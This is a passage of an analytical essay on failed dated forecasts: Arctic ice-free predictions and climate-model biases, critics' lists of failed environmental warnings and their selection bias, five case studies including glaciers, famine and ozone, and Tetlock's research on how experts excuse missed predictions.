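In his *Nobel Lecture* in December 2007, Gore cited one study estimating that the summer ice could be gone in less than 22 years, or by 2029, and another warning that it could happen "in as little as 7 years," or as early as 2014. Gavin considers this truthful reporting. He believes the 22-year figure came from a commentary that offered an expert guess of around 2030 because climate models were tracking the loss so badly. That date has not yet passed, and the later argument over Gore has been about 2014.

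Gore's speech at the Copenhagen climate talks in December 2009 is harder to defend. He cited a 75 percent chance that the ice cap would be completely ice-free during some summer months within five to seven years, the Red Deer Advocate reported. His office later said that he meant nearly ice-free. According to Snopes, Maslowski, whose work Gore was citing, told The Times of London that "it's unclear to me how this figure was arrived at." Extending a straight line to zero gives a date but no probability. By citing 75 percent, Gore implied that someone had weighed the other possible outcomes, which Maslowski's data did not support.

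### Wadhams and the physical basis

Peter Wadhams, a sea-ice researcher at Cambridge, and his allies instead fitted an exponential curve to ice thickness from PIOMAS, a University of Washington model that reconstructs the ice from observations. This kind of curve falls faster every year, so it reaches zero sooner than a straight line through the same recent points. A typical graph from about 2012 showed the Arctic becoming ice-free by 2015.

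A reader of climate scientist Ed Hawkins's blog, Climate Lab Book (2016), collected Wadhams's statements to the press. In October 2009 Wadhams expected ice-free summers within about 20 years. By November 2011 he was calling 2015 "a very serious prediction," and in August 2013 he gave 2015 as the latest possible date. A year later he still thought it very likely that the ice would fall below one million square kilometers by mid-September 2015. He became more specific and more confident as the losses steepened, and his more specific forecasts failed. The 2009 forecast runs to about 2029 and could still come true.

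In June 2015 Wadhams submitted a forecast of 0.98 million square kilometers of sea ice for September to a project that collects such forecasts from research groups. The actual figure was 4.6 million, so his forecast was 3.6 million too low, only three months ahead. In 2016 he moved the date of an ice-free summer to "next year or the year after that," and by then he was using an easier standard, under which only the central Arctic had to be clear enough for a ship to cross the North Pole.

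At a 2014 Royal Society workshop on Arctic ice loss, Wadhams showed a graph much like the earlier one. Gavin, another speaker, asked him whether the extrapolation had any physical basis, and Wadhams said it did not. He was still confident that the ice would be gone in the summer of 2015, less than a year away.

A physical basis mattered for these forecasts because the last ice differs from the ice that had already melted. Ted Scambos of the US National Snow and Ice Data Center told Carbon Brief that the final two million square kilometers should be thicker, since even a single winter piles up thick ice against the coasts of northern Canada and Greenland. A curve fitted to past losses can't account for this difference, because the ice cover had not yet shrunk that far.

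Gavin recalls that almost everyone in the field was unconvinced from the 2007 presentation onward. Comments from the time mostly support him, though they are less dismissive than his account suggests. Mark Serreze, a colleague of Scambos, told Pidcock in 2013 that an ice-free summer by 2016 was "extremely unlikely," but stood by his view that one could come as early as 2030. Walt Meier, at the same center, told BBC News in 2011 that he leaned toward 2040 or 2050, and that he would be very surprised by a date of 2013 but not totally surprised by 2019. He also praised Maslowski's model. These scientists gave the early dates a small chance, and some of their colleagues were prepared to bet against those dates, including in a wager with the climate writer Joseph Romm over whether the Arctic would be ice-free by 2020.

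### Models that lost ice too slowly

The forecasters who extrapolated were right that the climate models of the time lost ice too slowly. Maslowski and colleagues noted that the models behind the IPCC's 2007 report were, on average, about 30 years behind the observed September trend. One of the better global models also showed only patchy thinning of September ice between 1997 and 2003, while Maslowski's own model showed thinning across the Arctic, by up to two meters in places. In September 2012, ice extent was 49 percent below its 1979–2000 average. *When will the summer Arctic be nearly sea ice free?* described that loss as inconsistent with model projections, made just a few years earlier, that put a nearly ice-free summer in 2070 or later.

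Modeling groups around the world run their models in coordinated rounds, known as CMIP, so researchers can track their accuracy over time. *Predicted Arctic sea ice trends over time* (Gavin, 2025) compares three of these rounds with the satellite record for 1979–2024.

| Round | Approximate date | Average September loss per decade in the models | Observed loss per decade | Runs losing more than 10% per decade |
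|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMIP3 | 2003–2004 | 4.5% | 11% | 5 of 46 |
| CMIP5 | 2011–2013 | 8% | 11% | Nearly 40% |
| CMIP6 | By 2017–2018 | 11% | 13% | 40% |

The observed figure differs for CMIP6 because that comparison uses ice area and the others use ice extent. All three comparisons run to 2024, so they include the years after 2012, when ice loss slowed. Even so, the CMIP3 models simulated ice loss at less than half the observed rate, so their error was not just a result of making the comparison after a record low.

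The models have improved since then, but this is weaker evidence than the last row suggests. The developers of the CMIP6 models already knew that earlier models had lost ice too slowly, so matching the past trend was not a blind test. The match may also depend on a second error. Dirk Notz, a sea-ice scientist in Hamburg, explained in *Five things to understand about an “ice-free” Arctic* that the models that best matched the observed ice loss had too much global warming. Mitchell Bushuk of the US agency NOAA described them as "getting the right answer for the wrong reasons." With the correct amount of warming, they would lose too little ice. Errors also cancelled in the temperature models of the 1970s. The date these sea-ice models give for the first ice-free summer is reliable only if their errors keep cancelling until then.

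Some researchers tried to correct the models instead of abandoning them. *A sea ice free summer Arctic within 30 years* (2012) combined observations with the rates of loss in a selected subset of the CMIP5 models. It estimated that a nearly ice-free summer would arrive 14 to 36 years after 2007, with a median of 28. That gives a range of 2021 to 2043 and a median of 2035. The early end of the range has passed, but most of it is still ahead.

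Scientists looking at the same ice have forecast an ice-free summer both too early and, it seems, too late. The early forecasts were wrong, since 2013 and 2015 passed without one. A forecast of 2070 can't be tested yet, but the record has shown that the models that produced the late dates got the rate of ice loss wrong.

### The pause since 2005

The ice then declined much more slowly. The September trend that England and colleagues found for 2005–2024 was too small to distinguish from zero, and the slowdown appears in every month of the year. It also appears in the PIOMAS estimates of ice volume, which Maslowski and Wadhams had expected to run out. From 2010 to 2024, volume fell at about one seventh of its long-term rate, which is also too little to distinguish from no change.

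The team found such a pause in nearly 20 percent of simulations, using every CMIP5 and CMIP6 model with at least ten runs. Because models that lose ice too slowly might produce pauses too easily, the team repeated the count using only models with a realistic sensitivity to greenhouse gases, and then only those with a realistic amount of ice. The share hardly changed. Only two models produced no such pauses, and both are unusually sensitive.

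The team's odds on how much longer the pause will last are rough because they differ widely between models. The team also had to leave out models with fewer than five paused runs, and this omission could make pauses look more persistent than they are.

Internal variability explains much of the slowdown in most of these simulations. In over 85 percent of the cases the team examined, greenhouse gases and other forcing alone would have caused more ice loss than satellites observed, so natural swings must have held the loss back. It is less clear whether the forced loss has itself slowed, because about half the models show it slowing modestly since 2005 and about half show it speeding up. Smoke from northern forest fires, which standard simulations don't fully include, may also have affected the ice, but experiments with different models have given opposite results.

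Geography may also contribute to the pause. Thoman points out that the ice left in September now lies mostly north of 76°N, where the season of strong sunshine is much shorter. Ice farther south was easier to melt, and most of it is already gone by early September. The pause would then be partly a result of earlier losses, not just of favorable weather. But climate models include the same geography, and the long-term decline still resumes in their simulations.

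A few scientists had anticipated that the decline could pause. England and colleagues describe a 2011 study of six runs of one climate model, two of which showed no significant decline in September sea ice from 1979 to 2005 despite rising greenhouse gases. In 2015 another group concluded that pauses of several decades remained plausible during this century. Both groups' simulations showed how uneven the decline could be, though neither group predicted that a pause was about to begin. The extrapolated curves did not allow for a long pause.

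### Winter ice and the 2026 minimum

In July 2026, Chan, Silvano and Josey published *Record-low 2025 and 2026 ice extents restore Arctic winter sea-ice decline*, the analysis behind the National Oceanography Centre's announcement that the winter slowdown had ended. They divided the year into phases, including a growth phase from November to January and a peak phase in February and March. Between the winters of 2024 and 2025, average extent fell by 0.72 million square kilometers in the growth phase and 0.93 million in the peak phase, the largest year-to-year drops in the satellite record. The following winter, extent set another record low in the growth phase but recovered slightly in the peak phase, to the second-lowest on record.

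The team then looked for similar sudden drops in climate model runs and found that winter ice usually stayed low afterward. The 20-year peak-phase trend is now a significant decline again, and they estimated a probability above 75 percent that it would remain so through 2030. That estimate uses only 13 simulated events. The drop at the 2025 peak was also large enough to fall outside the range that covers 95 percent of the models' results.

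Two record winters were enough to restore statistical significance to the winter decline, which is a reason not to read too much into its absence. The 30-year winter trend had shown an uninterrupted decline throughout. The same caution applies to September, although the winter result does not establish how summer ice will change. Neither record winter followed a record-low late summer, and the summer after the second was not exceptional.

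That summer's minimum of 4.60 million square kilometers tied with 2008, 2010 and 2025 for tenth lowest, according to NSIDC. By Thoman's figures, it was still nearly 15 percent below the minimum of any year before 2007, so the decline since 1979 is clear.

But the tie with 2008 weakens the case for crediting Maslowski with the direction. He gave his date of 2013 to The Observer in 2008, and 18 years later the minimum was at the same level. Most of the decline that his defenders cite had already happened when he spoke. He correctly identified a trend that was under way, and the ice has since stayed low, but the September record after his forecast adds little evidence that he foresaw the direction.

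The observed record does not support the early dates either. The ice would have had to shrink by more than 5 million square kilometers per decade to fall from 4.13 million in 2007 to one million in 2013. The fastest 20-year trend ever observed is about 1.4 million per decade, and at that rate the ice would have reached one million around 2030.

### When the first ice-free summer might come

If the ice shrank by 1.4 million square kilometers per decade, it would fall from the 2026 minimum to the threshold in about 26 years. At 0.32 million, the average of the recent trends in England and colleagues' two data sets, it would take about 112 years. These figures are only illustrations, partly because they start from the year's lowest day but use trends in the September average, which is higher.

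Forecasts also need separate dates for the first ice-free day and the first ice-free month. The September average can fall below one million square kilometers only if the ice is below that level on at least one day, so the first ice-free day must come before or during the first ice-free month. A forecast of "the first ice-free summer" that does not specify day or month can give a date years away from another forecast's without contradicting it.

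Recent estimates still differ. *Five things to understand about an “ice-free” Arctic* describes two papers, published days apart in June 2023, that seemed to reach opposite conclusions. One argued that an ice-free summer could come sooner than expected because models had underestimated the effect of greenhouse gases on the ice. The other argued that models had underestimated natural variability, which could easily delay the average ice-free summer by a decade or more. A March 2024 paper argued that the first ice-free summer could come before 2030. For the September average, Jahn's high-emissions simulations gave dates from 2032 to 2053, and the 2019 statistical forecast put about 60 percent of its probability on the 2030s.

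The pause has made the early part of these ranges less likely. For the September average to fall below the threshold by 2039, it would have to drop by at least 3.6 million square kilometers in 13 years, or about 2.8 million per decade. That is twice the fastest 20-year rate on record. Weather could account for part of the drop, as it did in 2012, when a strong August storm broke up the ice. But even if the first ice-free September were a million square kilometers below the trend, the trend itself would have to fall by 2 million per decade. England and colleagues also caution that a longer pause would make an early ice-free summer less likely than in the raw model results.

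Internal variability alone spreads the date over about two decades, so Bushuk told NOAA's writers that he would distrust any forecast with a narrower range. Maslowski's forecast of 2016 had a range of six years.

England (2025), in *Why the recent slowdown in Arctic sea ice loss is only temporary*, compares the ice to a ball bouncing downhill, which can rise for a while but still ends up at the bottom. The models predict that faster loss will follow the current pause. In the simulations that paused, September ice then declined by an extra 0.6 million square kilometers per decade over the five years from 2024 to 2028. Five years is too short to test this prediction, because the extra loss would total about 0.3 million square kilometers by 2028, and the yearly minimum has often changed by more than that from one year to the next since 2007.

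If nearly 20 percent of runs show a pause in ice loss from 2005 to 2024, and about a quarter of those pauses last another ten years, then only about one run in twenty has a pause that lasts until 2034. If September ice is still holding steady then, chance will be a much less convincing explanation, and scientists will have good reason to suspect that the models now lose ice too fast.

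## Collections of failed environmental warnings

Maslowski's and Wadhams's dates for an ice-free Arctic are among many environmental deadlines that passed without the predicted event. In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) reviewed 79 forecasts of climate catastrophe made since 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed and all 48 forecasts were wrong, while the other 31 were not yet due.

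Those 48 forecasts are not independent, because forecasters borrow from each other, as Gore did from Maslowski. If they were independent trials of one method, 48 misses would put the method's true success rate below about 6 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Rode and Fischbeck also point out that apocalyptic forecasts "are observed only in their failure." If civilization had collapsed when predicted, nobody would be compiling the record, so the record of the most extreme forecasts could only contain failures. This does not explain the failed forecasts of lesser catastrophes, which would have left people to record them.

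### A horizon that does not shrink

A forecast's horizon is the number of years between the day someone makes it and the date it names. Rode and Fischbeck found an average horizon of 22 years for forecasts made before 2000 and 21 years for those made since.

If a catastrophe is coming on a fixed date, every year that passes brings it a year closer. But a forecaster with the average horizon would have named 2007 if writing in 1985 and 2031 if writing in 2010, so the expected date moved 24 years later over 25 years.

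Bad timing might explain any one of these forecasts, since the change may have been a little slower than expected or a natural swing may have hidden the trend. It is a weaker explanation for the whole group, because bad luck should also have made some catastrophes arrive early, and none did. The later forecasters could also see that earlier dates had passed. Their horizons should have become shorter if they thought the event was merely late, or longer if they thought their predecessors had overestimated the rate. The average horizon stayed about the same, which suggests that, as a group, they made neither adjustment. Perhaps they chose their horizons for some other reason, such as that twenty years is close enough to alarm people but too far off for anyone to check soon.

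A constant average horizon does not prove that anyone kept postponing the same event, because new warnings about new dangers may have replaced the expired ones. A constant horizon would also make sense for a danger that is equally likely every year, like an earthquake. But if the average wait for such a danger were 22 years, the chance of getting through 50 years without it would be only about one in ten. And most climate warnings concern changes that build up, so the remaining wait should get shorter over time.

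Forecasters did not mention uncertainty in 43 percent of the forecasts. Scientists mentioned it far more often than non-scientists, and forecasts that mentioned it had a smaller presence online. Rode and Fischbeck suggest that the media may be biased against uncertainty rather than against science. This affects any later collection, because the forecasts that people remember and can find are disproportionately confident.

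### The lists that critics keep

Critics of climate policy have made their own collections. The best known is probably *Wrong again*, which Myron Ebell and Steven Milloy compiled in 2019 for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. The Washington Times (2019) quoted their summary that "none of the apocalyptic predictions with due dates as of today have come true." According to *Goose eggs no climate doomsday warning has come true*, *Wrong again* has 30 entries, and its compilers wanted to show that the people behind failed predictions often hold respected positions in government and science.

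*The big list of failed climate predictions* (Watts 2014) is a reader's collection that Watts posted on his blog, Watts Up With That? A printout of it entered the record of a 2022 hearing in the US House of Representatives. In December 2026, the blog's editors were still maintaining its *Failed Climate Prediction Timeline*, which starts in 1960.

People who compile failed environmental warnings mostly want to judge whom to trust. *Here's How Wrong Past Environmental Predictions Have Been* (2017), by the economist Walter Williams, reviews old Earth Day predictions to judge how much confidence today's environmentalists deserve. The British writer Matt Ridley sees "apocaholism" in such warnings and says that the promised tipping points and existential threats have "consistently failed to materialize." The political scientist Bjorn Lomborg (2025) says that warnings of scarcity failed because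 people innovated, which raised supplies and lowered costs.

*Some Failed Climate Predictions* (2017), by a blogger who writes as Javier, is the most explicit of these collections about its method. Javier writes that "to qualify for this list, the prediction must have failed." He also includes predictions that could still come true only with a drastic and improbable change, predictions that observations are moving away from, and cases where scientists predicted both an outcome and its opposite. He concludes that mainstream climate science "usually gets things wrong."

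A list of failed forecasts cannot show that forecasts usually fail, because it leaves out the total number of forecasts. The same list of 30 failures could come from 40 dated forecasts, a failure rate of 75 percent, or from 3,000, a failure rate of 1 percent.

The blog HotWhopper, which follows Watts's site closely, raised this objection at the time. Its post *Give us your climate predictions Andy* (2017) argues that such lists leave out the predictions that came true, such as rising temperatures and seas, along with climate skeptics' own failed predictions of cooling. Ars Technica's *Climate contrarians predicted the world would cool—it didn't* (2021) goes through a set of those cooling predictions and notes that most relied on cycles, particularly solar ones. If its compiler picked the entries because they failed, the set can't show how often skeptics are wrong either.

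Lists of successes have the same defect, because people are more likely to remember an old paper if it held up. UGA Extension's *How did those early climate predictions turn out*, for example, describes a geographer's look back at "a couple of the older climate predictions," beginning with a 1967 paper that Manabe coauthored.

The remedy is to decide which forecasts to include before checking how they turned out. Hausfather and colleagues did this for temperature projections. Fabius Maximus' *Collect all climate forecasts* (2018), from a blog skeptical of climate alarm, similarly asked for a comprehensive list of forecasts, each with an event, a date or narrow date range, and a source anyone can check. Rode and Fischbeck's collection comes closer to this than the critics' lists do, since it includes forecasts whose dates have not yet passed. But it covers only catastrophes, so it can't be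 used to calculate a hit rate for climate science as a whole.

### Entries that had not failed

Some entries on the critics' lists break the compilers' own rules. In 2017, 13 years early, Javier counted Mark Serreze's forecast of an ice-free Arctic summer in 2030 as a failure. He also listed a 2005 forecast that polar bear numbers would fall by 30 percent over the next 35 to 50 years. HotWhopper's *Totally bat shit crazy Anthony Watts* (2014) found that most items on Watts's list either had dates between 2030 and 2100 or were already happening.

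Other entries include a deadline that the forecaster never gave. Hansen said in 1981 that warming over the next century might dislodge the West Antarctic ice, "eventually" raising the sea by 15 to 20 feet. Javier spread that rise evenly over a hundred years, calculated that 25 years should have brought 4 feet, and called the prediction "more than 94% wrong, so far." A UN official, Noel Brown, said in 1989 that rising seas could wipe out entire nations if the warming trend was not reversed by 2000. He gave 2000 as the deadline for action, not as the date by which the nations would be gone.

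The lists are still useful. One documented miss refutes the claim that no serious scientist ever made such a forecast, and the compilers preserve the original wording. Some entries are real errors. Javier compares the IPCC's 1990 estimate of 0.3°C of warming per decade with an observed 0.12 to 0.19°C per decade up to 2017. On his figures, the IPCC got the direction right, but its rate was at least 50% too high. A bare list doesn't distinguish that error from the very different one of getting the direction wrong.

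### Five cases

Five of the most frequently cited failures went wrong in different ways.

| Warning | What failed | What held | Is "right direction" fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montana's glaciers gone by 2020 | The date | The glaciers are shrinking | Yes |
| Himalayan glaciers gone by 2035 | The source | The glaciers are shrinking | Of the ice, but not as credit for the forecast |
| 50 million environmental refugees by 2010 | The consequence | The world is warming | No |
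| Mass starvation in the 1970s | The date, direction and consequence | Population kept growing | No |
| Severe loss of the ozone layer | The condition, because governments acted | The chemistry | Yes |

### Glaciers in Montana and the Himalaya

Signs in Montana's Glacier National Park used to tell visitors that its glaciers would be gone by 2020. The original date was 2030. Hall and Fagre (2003), in *Modeled climate-induced glacier change in Glacier National Park, 1850-2100*, simulated a single basin under two climate scenarios. All the basin's glaciers disappeared by 2030 in one scenario, but they melted more slowly in the other, which was based on a linear extrapolation of temperatures. According to the National Park Service, some experts reasoned that if the basin's two main glaciers, Blackfoot and Jackson, melted, the rest of the park's would too, because those two are relatively large.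 An early US Geological Survey web page still made the 2030 date conditional on temperatures rising as forecast.

By 2009 the two glaciers seemed to be melting faster than the model had predicted, and researchers informally moved the date up to 2020. The park's superintendent told National Parks Traveler (2019) that several winters of heavy snow had since slowed the retreat. Jackson Glacier lost only 5 percent of its area between 2005 and 2015, according to the National Park Service's *Jackson Glacier Throughout Time*. The USGS told the park in 2017 that the date no longer held, but CNN's *Glacier National Park is replacing signs* reported that the park lacked the money to change the signs at once. According to the new text, printed in the Washington Free Beacon, when the glaciers disappear "depends on how and when we act."

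Snow was only part of the reason the forecast date was too early. USGS concedes in *Status of Glaciers in Glacier National Park* that its earlier modeling forecast a "premature demise" because it left out ice volume and other physical factors. Thin, spread-out ice melts quickly, but the ice that remains is high and shaded, so it melts more slowly. People who extrapolated past trends to predict when Arctic sea ice would disappear made much the same mistake.

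The forecasts got the direction right, since every named glacier in the park shrank between 1966 and 2015, by 39 percent on average. Daniel Fagre, who coauthored the 2003 paper, says in NASA's *World of Change* that "people focus too much on the date, but the basic story is still true." That is fair, but he then gave another date, saying that tiny remnants might last 10 to 15 years beyond 2030. Smalley (2025), in *Though diminished, glaciers may persist through end of century*, reports that researchers now expect some ice to survive into the 2100s, though the glaciers continue to lose volume even where their area has steadied. In 2009, researchers forecast that the ice would be gone in 11 years. If the last of it melts in 2100, it will have taken about eight times as long. The direction was also easier to forecast than the date, because the glaciers had been retreating since about 1850.

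Critics still often use the Montana sign. *Decades Of Ice-Related Climate Misinformation Drove False Claim* (Shellenberger, 2026) opens with a picture of it, then argues that failing bedrock, not a melting glacier, set off the deadly August 2026 flood in Nepal. Shellenberger may be right about the bedrock, but the sign's wrong date is not evidence for or against his explanation.

The Himalayan date is a worse error, because nobody had calculated it. In its 2007 report on the impacts of climate change, the IPCC called the likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 "very high." *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation* (Cogley et al., 2010), a letter to *Science*, traced the claim to a World Wildlife Fund report, which cited a news story about an unpublished study. The study gave no date for the glaciers' disappearance. In its next sentence, the IPCC said their area would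 shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometers by 2035, although Himalayan glaciers cover only about 33,000. Someone had apparently miscopied a 1996 document that gave those areas for all the world's glaciers and the year as 2350.

Cogley and his coauthors also calculated that for the date to be right, the glaciers would have to lose ice 25 times as fast between 1999 and 2035 as they had between 1960 and 1999. That speedup is implausible enough to reject the date before 2035.

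In January 2010 the IPCC admitted that its authors had not properly applied its standards of evidence. It stood by its broader conclusion that glacier losses would accelerate during the century, and so far they have. The Hindu Kush Himalaya lost 12 percent of its glacier area and 9 percent of its ice between 1990 and 2020, according to Down To Earth's *Ice loss rate in the Hindukush Himalaya doubled since 2000* (2026). At that average rate the remaining ice would last about 300 more years, and at twice the rate about 150. A regional research center projected in 2023 that up to 80 percent could be gone by 2100, according to Global Voices' *Himalayan icecap is melting faster than predicted* (2023). *Two Himalayan glaciers record highest annual ice loss* (Das, 2026) describes record losses on two monitored glaciers in 2025–26.

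The ice is changing in the direction the IPCC described, but "right direction, wrong date" is too generous a label for the 2035 claim, because it implies that someone estimated a date and got one that was too early. The glaciologists whose measurements supported the broader conclusion deserve the credit for the direction.

### Refugees and famine

Javier's list gives several versions of the refugee forecast. In 2005 Janos Bogardi of the United Nations University said that environmental damage might create up to 50 million refugees by 2010. In 2008 the UN diplomat Srgjan Kerim cited estimates of 50 to 200 million "environmental migrants" by 2010, and the UN Environment Programme published a map of where the 50 million would come from. In 2011 Cristina Tirado of UCLA said that 50 million refugees would enter the global north by 2020.

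Tirado's version failed, since no such influx arrived. The earlier versions are hard to score because "up to 50 million" is consistent with any smaller number, including zero, and a migrant need not be a refugee. Javier's own test is no better. He says that by 2017 only one person had claimed refugee status because of climate change, a man from Kiribati whose case failed in a New Zealand court. But the 1951 Refugee Convention covers people fleeing persecution, not drought or flooding, and someone who loses a farm and moves to the nearest city does not claim refugee status.

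The forecast was about how many people would move, so it can't fairly be defended as right in direction just because the world warmed. That defense would need evidence that environmental displacement had risen, and by roughly how much, which a temperature record can't provide.

The famine forecasts of Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, failed more completely. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), he wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s regardless of any emergency programs. By 1970, as Williams quotes him, he expected at least 100 to 200 million people a year to be starving to death within ten years. At the time, roughly 50 million people a year were dying from all causes.

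Famines did follow, including one in Bangladesh in 1974, but none came anywhere near that scale. Ehrlich also got the direction wrong. He expected population to grow faster than the food supply, but according to figures that Javier cites, the food available per person rose 26 percent, from 2,220 kilocalories a day in the early 1960s to 2,790 in 2006–2008, while the population more than doubled. Counting that population growth as the direction of the forecast would give Ehrlich credit for something anyone could have predicted from a census.

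In the 1980s Ehrlich cited the physicist John Holdren as saying that famines caused by carbon dioxide might kill as many as a billion people before 2020. This warning had a different cause and a later date than Ehrlich's earlier famine warning. It is the clearest example among the five cases of a predicted catastrophe that stayed the same while its date moved.

### Ozone, and warnings that prevent what they predict

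Ridley includes the warning about the ozone layer in his catalogue of exaggerated scares. In the 1970s, chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later phased them out, and the worst losses did not occur.

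The warning about ozone loss does not belong in these collections. It was a projection that severe loss would follow if CFC emissions continued. They did not continue, partly because people believed the warning, so the absence of severe loss is no evidence against it. A list of expired warnings will always count a success like this as a failure, and a more effective warning will look like a more complete failure.

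Anyone whose prediction fails can say that the warning prevented the harm. To use this defense, a forecaster should be able to show that people acted, that their action removed the cause, and that the harm would otherwise have followed. For ozone, the evidence is good on each point. The Antarctic hole had opened before the treaty, and scientists could measure the chlorine compounds responsible. Ehrlich can't use this defense, because he had said that no program would prevent the famines. Plant breeders were also developing the high-yielding wheat that helped to feed India and Pakistan before his book came out.

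One ozone warning did miss its date. NASA scientists found very high levels of chlorine monoxide over the Arctic and announced in February 1992 that a major ozone hole could open there that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, so the icy clouds on which much of the ozone destruction takes place did not form, and no hole appeared. The treaty played no part in this. In the very cold winter of 2010–11, Arctic ozone fell to a record low, comparable to some years in the Antarctic. It would be a stretch to call this the 1992 hole arriving 19 years late, since each winter is a separate chance for a hole to form, but it did show that the danger NASA described was real.

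### Evidence that scientists understate change

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) recount the 1992 warning in *Climate change prediction* to argue that climate scientists lean toward caution rather than alarm. Conservative newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf, and a spokesman said the agency would not put out another press release "until we have a complete story to tell." Brysse and colleagues think such attacks reinforce the restraint already prized in scientific culture, which leads scientists to demand more evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for a dull one. They call the result "erring on the side of least drama."

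Brysse and colleagues draw their evidence partly from interviews and partly from IPCC reports. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told them that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than what the IPCC published. When the IPCC projected sea-level rise in 2007, its scientists knew that parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing faster than models could explain. They had no reliable way to forecast this, so they assumed that the ice would keep flowing at about the same rate. That gave a rise of 0.18 to 0.59 meters by 2100, whereas some scientists soon afterward published estimates as high as two meters. Brysse and colleagues accept that it is too early to know whether the IPCC's figure was too low.

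Only some of the other evidence that Brysse and colleagues gave has held up. They wrote just after the record Arctic melt of 2012, and summer ice has declined much more slowly since then, although older models still underestimate the decline over the whole record. They also counted as support the fact that emissions were tracking the highest scenarios, but scenario designers have since dropped the highest path as implausible. The old temperature projections that Hausfather and colleagues checked show little sign of bias in either direction. Brysse and colleagues also cite an analysis by Pielke which found that the IPCC's 1990 report had overestimated both warming and sea-level rise.

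A New York Times opinion piece went further than the evidence allows when it said that scientists had badly underestimated climate change. In Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, the Harvard researcher Alexis Berg objected that scientists had been making broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s.

The critics' lists and Brysse's argument can both be partly right, because they are mostly about different people. Brysse and colleagues studied the IPCC's reports on physical science, which large committees write by consensus. The lists draw heavily on interviews, speeches and press coverage, where forecasters who leave out the uncertainty get more attention. Even the IPCC's error about Himalayan glaciers was in its report on impacts, not the one on physical science.

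Sea level is the best example of a change that came sooner than forecast. In 2001 the IPCC projected a rise of less than 2 millimeters a year. Brysse and colleagues note that the sea actually rose 3.3 millimeters a year from 1993 to 2006, or about 43 millimeters in 13 years. At 2 millimeters a year, that rise would have taken more than 21 years, so the sea reached that height at least eight years early. The 2001 projection was dated, documented and wrong by a wide margin, which should qualify it for Javier's list, but his section on sea level does not mention it.

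## How experts and audiences react when the date passes

Forecasters have to decide how to treat their own misses as well as other people's. For *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998), Philip Tetlock interviewed 93 specialists again after the end of the five-year period covered by their forecasts about the Soviet Union, South Africa or Canada. The main questions were whether the Soviet Communist Party would keep power, whether white minority rule would last in South Africa, and whether Quebec would leave Canada.

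He asked them to rate several explanations of the outcome on a nine-point scale. One was the off-on-timing defense, which holds that the predicted event has not happened yet but will. Specialists whose forecasts had failed gave it 6.1 on average, against 4.5 from those who had been right. Since 4.5 is close to the middle of the scale, even specialists with no failure to excuse did not dismiss the idea that timing is partly luck. Among those whose forecasts had failed, the failures did little to reduce their confidence in their own understanding of the country.

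The results varied widely by country. Among the Canada specialists, those who had been wrong gave the defense 8.0 and those who had been right gave it 4.4. Among the South Africa specialists, the figures were 3.7 and 4.0, which show no sign of the effect. The figures for single countries are rough, because there were only about 31 specialists per country on average, and Tetlock then divided them into right and wrong. Even so, a specialist can plead bad timing only if the event still looks possible. In 1995, 49.4 percent of Quebec's voters had backed sovereignty, so it was easy to believe that the next vote would go the other way. It was much harder to argue that white minority rule in South Africa would soon return.

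Tetlock cautioned that the defense may sometimes be sound, since some predicted events do arrive late. His results help to explain why forecasters go on citing forecasts that missed their dates, because people find this excuse more convincing when they need one. The results can't show whether a particular forecaster is justified in using it, which depends on what has happened since to the thing being forecast.

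### The three countries since

Quebec is still part of Canada, about three decades after the forecasts' deadline. The separatist Parti Québécois won the provincial election of October 5, 2026, but without a majority. Its leader has pledged another referendum after Donald Trump leaves office, according to Newsday's *Quebec separatists vowing independence vote win an election* (2026). Global News' *PQ leader says referendum not immediate priority* (2026) reported that he had made the plan a lower priority. The political scientist Daniel Béland told the Associated Press that support for independence was about 30 percent, low by historical standards.

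The specialists who argued most strongly that they were wrong only about the timing have not been proved right, and the trend has moved against them. Poll and referendum results aren't directly comparable, but a fall from 49 percent to about 30 is hard to explain as a delay.

Alberta voted two weeks later on whether to hold a binding referendum on leaving Canada. About 75 percent chose to stay, according to preliminary results in BNN Bloomberg's *‘I will honour this mandate’* (2026), and Elections Alberta's *Referendum Official Results* (2026) put turnout on that question at 70.4 percent. A vote to leave would not have made a forecast about Quebec correct, but someone who had predicted that "Canada will break up" could have claimed it as a success. This is a good reason to ask for a forecast's exact wording before accepting that the event is merely late.

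In Russia, the Communists lost power in 1991. A comeback looked possible in the mid-1990s, when they were the largest party in parliament. In September 2026 they came second with 37 of 450 seats, against 349 for the ruling party, according to Meduza's *United Russia won 349 of 450 seats in Russia’s new State Duma* (2026). The Moscow Times' *United Russia Wins Record State Duma Majority* (2026) called the outcome "all but predetermined," because the authorities had barred real opposition from the ballot. The seat count is therefore poor evidence of what Russians want, though there is little doubt about who holds power. South Africa has not returned to minority rule since 1994, when it held its first election open to all races.

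### What the larger study added

Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) drew on nearly 20 years of forecasts from 284 experts. Collins's review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes a test of how far the experts changed their minds. Tetlock had asked them beforehand how likely each outcome would be if their own view of the situation was right, and how likely if it was wrong. From those answers he could calculate how much a surprising result should have changed their views.

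How far experts revised their confidence depended on how they thought. Those who drew on many different ideas, whom Tetlock called foxes, moved about 59 percent of the amount their own earlier answers implied. Hedgehogs, who applied one big idea to everything, moved about 19 percent, and in some exercises they moved the wrong way. If an expert's earlier answers implied a drop from 80 percent confidence to 50, a typical fox would have ended at about 62 percent and a typical hedgehog at about 74.

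Many experts also said that their prediction had nearly come true and that the miss should not count against them, but almost none made the same allowance for rivals. Others remembered giving what happened a higher probability than they actually had, which is one practical reason to write forecasts down. Some said they had made "the right mistake," meaning that a false alarm was better than a missed danger. That can be reasonable, since a warning may be worth giving even if the danger is unlikely. But when Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for this, the hedgehogs still did worse than the foxes.

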